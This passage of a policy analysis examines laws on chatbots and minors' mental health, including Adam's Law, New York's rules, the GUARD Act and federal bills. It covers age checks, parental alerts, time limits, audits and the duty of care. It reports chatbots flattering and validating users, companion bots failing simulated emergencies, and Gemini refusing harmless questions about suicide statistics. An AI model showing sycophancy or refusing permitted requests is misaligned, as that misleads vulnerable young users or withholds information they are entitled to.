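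Illinois has, in McBain's summary, essentially banned the use of AI for therapeutic decisions about mental health. He thinks the law is largely unenforceable. A state can inspect a hospital or clinic, but he doubts that the law will have any effect when a teenager at home tells ChatGPT about a fight at school. He also expects lawyers to argue at length over what "therapeutic decisionmaking" means.

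A ban can still protect people who go to a clinic expecting a licensed therapist. However, it mainly affects purpose-built mental health chatbots, the only kind with good trial evidence of benefit. It does not restrict the general-purpose chatbots that most young people use, and nobody has properly tested how those affect depression.

Ambrose prefers Utah's law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, which involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing these products. The law also calls for testing to ensure a chatbot poses no greater risk than a human therapist would. That aim is sensible, but to meet it a company would need to know how often human therapy harms patients and then measure the same thing for its chatbot. A trial like Therabot's, which used a waiting list as the comparison, would not show how a chatbot's risk compares with a therapist's.

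Adam's Law comes closer to covering McBain's example of a teenager at home. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the product is an FDA-regulated medical device. Whyte asked for much the same rule for users of all ages. Ambrose objects to any ban on medical information, arguing that people are free to search for it online and should be free to ask a chatbot to summarise it.

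The California law partly avoids this objection. It forbids diagnosis and treatment, so a chatbot could probably still give a girl general information about the signs of depression. The law expressly protects information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances, but does not mention depression. A cautious company might therefore train its chatbot to say less than the law allows.

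### Age checks and bans

The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, is the best-known proposal for a ban. As introduced, it would require age verification for AI companions and prohibit minors from using them. It would also outlaw chatbots of any kind that encourage minors to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in late April 2026.

Figueroa cited this bill as an example of focusing on acute harm while neglecting emotional dependence. That is not entirely fair, because keeping minors off companion chatbots is about the strictest rule against dependence on them that Congress could pass. But she is right that the bill might do nothing for a boy who relies on ChatGPT.

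The ban's effect depends largely on which chatbots count as companions. Ambrose describes it as covering chatbots that simulate friendship or companionship. If a court applied that to ChatGPT, OpenAI could keep its teenage users by stopping the product from talking like a friend, and the ban would then work as the kind of design rule Figueroa wants. But if ordinary warmth counted as simulated friendship, teenagers might lose access to a tool they mostly use for homework.

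The evidence for treating companion chatbots more strictly than general-purpose ones is fairly good. In the test by Brewster's team, companions handled simulated emergencies far worse. Ambrose replies that a ban would cut young people off from support at any hour, and that children often get around bans. The second objection seems stronger, because a teenager who evades a ban could end up with a less careful product. The loss of support may not be large, since one small trial with adults found that a companion had no overall effect on loneliness.

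California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill, fell between a ban and a list of duties. It would have barred minors from any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or certain other conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but promised to work on another bill. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. Child safety and civil society groups objected to bypassing the legislature, and the two sponsors dropped the measure. Much of the measure's framework reappeared in Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported.

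#### Accuracy and privacy

Any rule that applies only to minors requires companies to find out which users are minors. Ambrose points out that a company cannot exclude children without checking adults too, and that some adults have no government identity document. Software that estimates age from a face is less intrusive than checking documents. Ambrose cites a "positive rate" of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds at Yoti, an age estimation company. Legislators also need to know how often such software mistakes adults for minors. A system that classed everyone who looked under 25 as a minor would identify nearly all the children, but it would also make millions of young adults prove their age.

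OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, but its method missed testers who had registered as adults and then said outright that they were 13. A law that relied on such a method would probably miss children who gave a false age, including those most determined to keep using the adult product.

Legislators have tried to limit how much data the checks collect:

- **California:** Adam's Law relies mainly on an age bracket sent by the phone's operating system or app store. The chatbot company learns roughly how old the user is without seeing a document.
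- **New York:** Providers must use several methods, at least one of which does not need government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. These details come from LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.
- **ITIF's proposal:** A parent would set a "child flag" once on a device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it.

The California and ITIF approaches are similar, and both seem better for privacy than having each chatbot company inspect passports. But under either approach, a child who borrows a parent's phone or sets up a device as an adult will appear to be one.

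Adam's Law also lets an operator skip the age check if it gives every user the protections meant for children. Doing so would protect the young adults in the RAND study as well. However, those protections include limits on daily use, which few companies would want to impose on paying adults.

#### Free speech

Age limits might also violate users' First Amendment rights, even if a chatbot has none, because the amendment protects a right to receive information as well as a right to speak. Ambrose makes this argument on behalf of minors and of adults who refuse to give up their anonymity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar concern about a social media law that Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law, saying the social media law would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences", Lecher reports.

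Neither side has clearly won the closest court case, which concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, an earlier law on online services that children are likely to use. Courts blocked parts of the law because of vague wording and free-speech problems, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119*. But in 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the whole law was invalid because it regulated speech based on content. A chatbot law with narrow, well-defined duties therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving, while a broad ban would be at greater risk. In August, JCOTS said it was too early to tell whether anyone would challenge the state chatbot laws on these grounds.

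### Parental controls, alerts and time limits

In April 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which focuses on parental control. Parents could set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and notifications. According to Ambrose, the bill would require family accounts for overseeing children under 13. That requirement would cover only the youngest respondents in the RAND surveys, the 12-year-olds, and older teenagers are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice.

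Ambrose likes the role the bill gives parents, since families differ and a parent usually knows more about a child than a legislator does. The weakness of any such scheme is that many parents never touch the controls. Adam's Law deals with this by making the strict settings the default for everyone under 18:

- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into the next, with some exceptions from the age of 16.
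- It sends no push notifications.
- A session lasts at most one hour.
- A child can spend at most two hours a day on an operator's chatbots.

Only a parent with a linked account can loosen these settings. They therefore protect a child even if the parents do nothing, and they give a teenager who wants more time a reason either to involve a parent or to claim to be 18.

#### Alerts to parents

Alerts are the hardest of these measures to judge. In the second RAND survey, 63% of users had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for advice. An alert could save the life of a boy whose parents don't know he is suicidal. But if he uses ChatGPT because he wants secrecy, the prospect of an alert may stop him from mentioning suicide there at all. He would then get neither his parents' help nor a referral.

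Parents can also be the cause of the problem. Ambrose warns about proposals to give parents logs of their children's chatbot conversations, because some teenagers ask about sexuality, health or relationships when they feel unsafe raising these subjects at home. An alert about imminent danger reveals much less than a log and is easier to justify.

Under Adam's Law, the operator may alert a parent only if this does not risk serious harm to the child. It must tell the child that it is alerting a parent, and it can offer the crisis line instead of sending an alert. Children with linked accounts must also be told in advance that a parent may hear about signs of danger. This warning is honest, but it could discourage them from seeking help.

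Nobody can tell from the surveys which effect is larger. A company could find out by explaining the alerts differently to two randomly chosen groups of teenagers, then comparing how many in each group mentioned suicidal thoughts and how many reached a counsellor. Such a trial would need careful ethical review and a crisis referral for everyone who needed one. Until someone runs it, giving operators a choice seems wiser than making alerts compulsory in every case.

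Adam's Law also requires companies to keep some very sensitive records. If a company has alerted a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in a case linked to the chatbot conversations, it must keep for at least three years any conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. These records would help a family find out what had happened, but they are also the sort that 41 states did not want Character.AI to sell. Adam's Law prohibits the sale of children's personal information.

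#### Time limits

Ambrose calls government time limits blunt and says children will evade them with extra accounts. They may not need extra accounts, because the daily limit applies to each operator separately. A girl who has used up her two hours on ChatGPT can switch to Gemini.

The evidence for a two-hour limit is weak. The two-week experiment tested giving up AI completely, and the MIT researchers did not assign how long people used a chatbot. Most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice "hardly ever" do so, and the limit would affect them only if they used the chatbot heavily for other things.

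The one-hour limit would affect the small group who talk to a chatbot for hours, including some who may have nobody else to talk to. The default settings contain no exception for a conversation about suicide. An operator would presumably still have to give a crisis referral, but the law would be clearer if it said that a session must not end at the one-hour mark while a child is in danger.

### Flattery and emotional dependence

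California and New York have also begun to regulate Figueroa's main concern. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of the child, or expressing romantic interest. The chatbot must not discourage the child from taking breaks or from telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns, and it must avoid "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

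The experiment with British adults supports the limits on relationship-seeking talk. The law mostly restricts what chatbots do, and it does not adopt Figueroa's further idea that they should actively send teenagers back to their parents and friends.

The wording on flattery may miss the more harmful kind of sycophancy, which is approval without praise. A chatbot can tell a boy that he was right to ignore his friend without praising him, and in the experiments by Cheng's team, approval swayed people whatever the chatbot's tone. An earlier draft of the California bill came closer to the research by defining sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires where the main purpose or effect is to optimise engagement. But that would have been harder to prove in court, because a prosecutor would need evidence of the purpose of the chatbot's agreement or its effect on engagement.

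Ambrose thinks legislators should leave sycophancy alone because users prefer agreeable answers, people disagree about what counts as flattery, and research from Anthropic classified only 9% of its chatbot's answers as sycophantic. Ambrose suggests that companies could instead let parents adjust how agreeable a chatbot is. Sycophancy is hard to define, but users' preference for it is a weak reason not to regulate it. Ambrose cites experiments by Cheng's team to show that users like flattery even when the advice is bad, but Cheng's team concluded from the same result that companies will not fix the problem on their own because customers reward it.

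New York's law has a similar problem with definitions. From 1 January 2027, it bars 12 broad categories of "unsafe" features for minors and for users whose age the company has not checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company unsure where that line is may make its chatbot cold or have it refuse personal questions.

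JCOTS recommends that legislators regulate design features, not content, partly because lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. A limit on notifications clearly regulates design, but a rule against flattery is harder to classify, because a company designs the tendency to flatter but the flattery itself consists of words. Legislators could reduce the risk of a free speech challenge by requiring companies to measure the tendency over many conversations, as Cheng's team did, instead of penalising single replies.

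### Audits and the duty of care

Adam's Law also comes the closest so far to requiring the audits McBain asked for. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps against those it finds. An outside auditor must then check the operator's compliance, with the first audit due by 2029.

The legislature weakened these provisions during the summer. The table compares the 25 June version of the bill, which the Assembly committee analysed, with the law that Newsom signed.

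| Subject | Bill in June | Law signed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | By 2029, then every two years, and before a change that the company's own assessment rates as riskier |
| What the attorney general receives | Full report | Summary, with the full report on request "for cause" |
| What the public receives | Yearly report by the attorney general | High-level summary from each company |
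| Researchers' access to audit data | Yes, in anonymised form | None |
| Alert to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk | As soon as practicable after an imminent threat, or a crisis line connection instead |
| Punitive damages for families | Named in the bill | Not named |

McBain proposed that a scientific body agree on benchmarks and that governments test companies against them. Under Adam's Law, each company instead designs its own risk assessment, then chooses and pays the auditor, though payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has suitable policies and follows them. Two companies could both pass even if their chatbots answer a suicidal child very differently, and a parent reading the public summaries might not be able to tell.

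Two years is also a long time between audits, given how much safety varied across three successive OpenAI models. The law requires a new risk assessment for every substantial change, but an extra audit follows only if that assessment shows a higher risk, so the company has a say in whether an outsider checks its work.

Startups complained that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on them, and the final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. The exemption protects competition, but it would almost certainly have covered Character.AI, whose platform attracted a winning bid of little more than $32 million. It would probably also cover many of the companion chatbots that did worst in emergencies. Offering small companies a cheaper standard test might have been better than exempting them.

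In the same week, Newsom signed two bills that set standards for independent auditors of AI tools, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site. Such standards are useful, but they do not define what makes a chatbot safe.

Adam's Law includes a duty to reduce identified risks, which makes it a limited version of the duty of care that Nonnecke wants from Congress. Ambrose objects that a duty of care is too vague, and that companies would face costly lawsuits and might protect themselves by removing helpful material on suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. The objection has some force, since Gemini once refused to answer even harmless questions about suicide statistics.

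California narrows the duty by counting psychological harm only if it is severe and a company could reasonably have foreseen it. A family can sue only for actual harm from breaches of specified duties, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. These limits should prevent trivial lawsuits, but they would probably also leave a teenager who gradually stops confiding in friends without a claim.

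The duty still has a loophole, because a company must reduce only the risks that its own assessment identifies. A less careful assessment may therefore leave it with less to fix. To prevent this, the law requires companies to describe their methods, cite the research they consulted and explain any decision to use only public benchmarks. Common tests set by someone other than the companies would be more reliable.

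### AI literacy lessons

People who agree on little else support lessons about AI. Figueroa suggests policymakers could require them, and Ambrose wants schools and companies to teach children to recognise unreliable information and unhealthy relationships with technology. McBain notes that many states already require schools to teach about mental health, and thinks AI could fit into those classes. A teacher could discuss when a chatbot is and isn't useful, instead of treating every use as cheating.

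Neither McBain nor Ambrose cites a trial in which such lessons changed what teenagers did. Lessons that only explain how chatbots work may achieve little, because people in the flattery experiments were swayed even when they knew the reply came from a machine. Practice might help more, such as having pupils describe the same quarrel to a chatbot from each side and see whether it agrees both times.

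Lessons carry few risks for privacy or free speech, and they could reach 18-year-olds before they leave school. But they don't help a girl whose chatbot fails to give her a crisis number tonight. Legislators would be wrong to treat lessons as a substitute for rules on chatbots.

### Congress and conflicting state laws

JCOTS, Ambrose, and Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describe the main federal proposals on children and chatbots.

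| Bill | Introduced | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | October 2025 | Age verification for AI companions, and a ban on them for minors |
| SAFE BOTs Act, later part of the KIDS Act | December 2025 | Disclosures, crisis referrals and break reminders for minors |
| CHATBOT Act | April 2026 | Family accounts, parental controls and no targeted advertising |
| SAFE KIDS Act | June 2026 | A federal framework for child safety, privacy and parents' control |
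| CHAT Act 2.0 | July 2026 | Different rules for different types of chatbot, with self-reported ages |

The House passed the KIDS Act, a wider package on children's online safety, on 29 June. The Senate's versions of some measures differed, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) described the outcome as unclear. On 5 August a Senate committee approved four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. None of the bills in the table appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse.

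The chatbot rules in the House package closely resemble SB 243. They would require a disclosure, a crisis referral and a break reminder after three hours, which would give a basic protocol to states that have none. But the original SAFE BOTs Act would also have blocked states from legislating on the same matters. JCOTS does not list that provision in its summary of the wider package. If the provision became law, children in California could lose some of their newer protections in exchange for rules that McBain already considers weak.

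Companies can reasonably complain that some state rules may conflict, and LaCasse reports growing concern about a patchwork of state laws. California will require operators to preserve certain conversations about self-harm for three years. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said that chatbots there could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's mental health. Unless New York's law has a suitable exception, a company would need to know which state a child was in before deciding whether to delete the conversation.

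Most differences between state rules are less serious, because a company can obey the stricter rule everywhere. A federal law could set a minimum and still let states go further, except where their rules contradict each other. Small companies would have more rules to learn than under a single national standard, but children would not have to wait for the House and Senate to agree.

### Finding out whether the rules work

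A law can change what companies do only if someone enforces it. JCOTS warns that state attorneys general are often short of resources, and that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law. California also lets families sue, which puts more pressure on companies without requiring the state to hire more staff. But a family can usually sue only after a child has been harmed, and must first discover that a chatbot was involved.

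Researchers can fairly easily find out whether the laws change chatbots. They could run the same simulated conversations on ordinary teenage accounts before and after 1 July 2027, and compare accounts in California with those in a state without such a law. If companies apply California's rules everywhere, the comparison between states will show no difference, even though the law may have helped children across the country. The comparison over time would then be more useful, but only if researchers start before the law takes effect.

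Measuring the effect on young people is much harder. Depression and suicide attempts among adolescents had already fallen from their 2021 levels before most of these rules existed. Neither a further fall nor a rise after 2027 would prove whether Adam's Law had worked. Current surveys are also too small to show this. RAND's second survey had about 1,000 respondents, and if they were spread like the US population, only around 120 lived in California.

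Some of the bills would pay for better evidence. The SAFE BOTs Act would have the federal health department spend four years tracking the mental health of minors who use chatbots, and the CHATBOT Act would direct the National Science Foundation to study how chatbots affect children's social development. A long study is the right way to look for dependence, which develops slowly. But companies will replace their models many times in four years, so reviewing their risk assessments and incident reports after the first year, as JCOTS suggests, would give legislators information to act on sooner.
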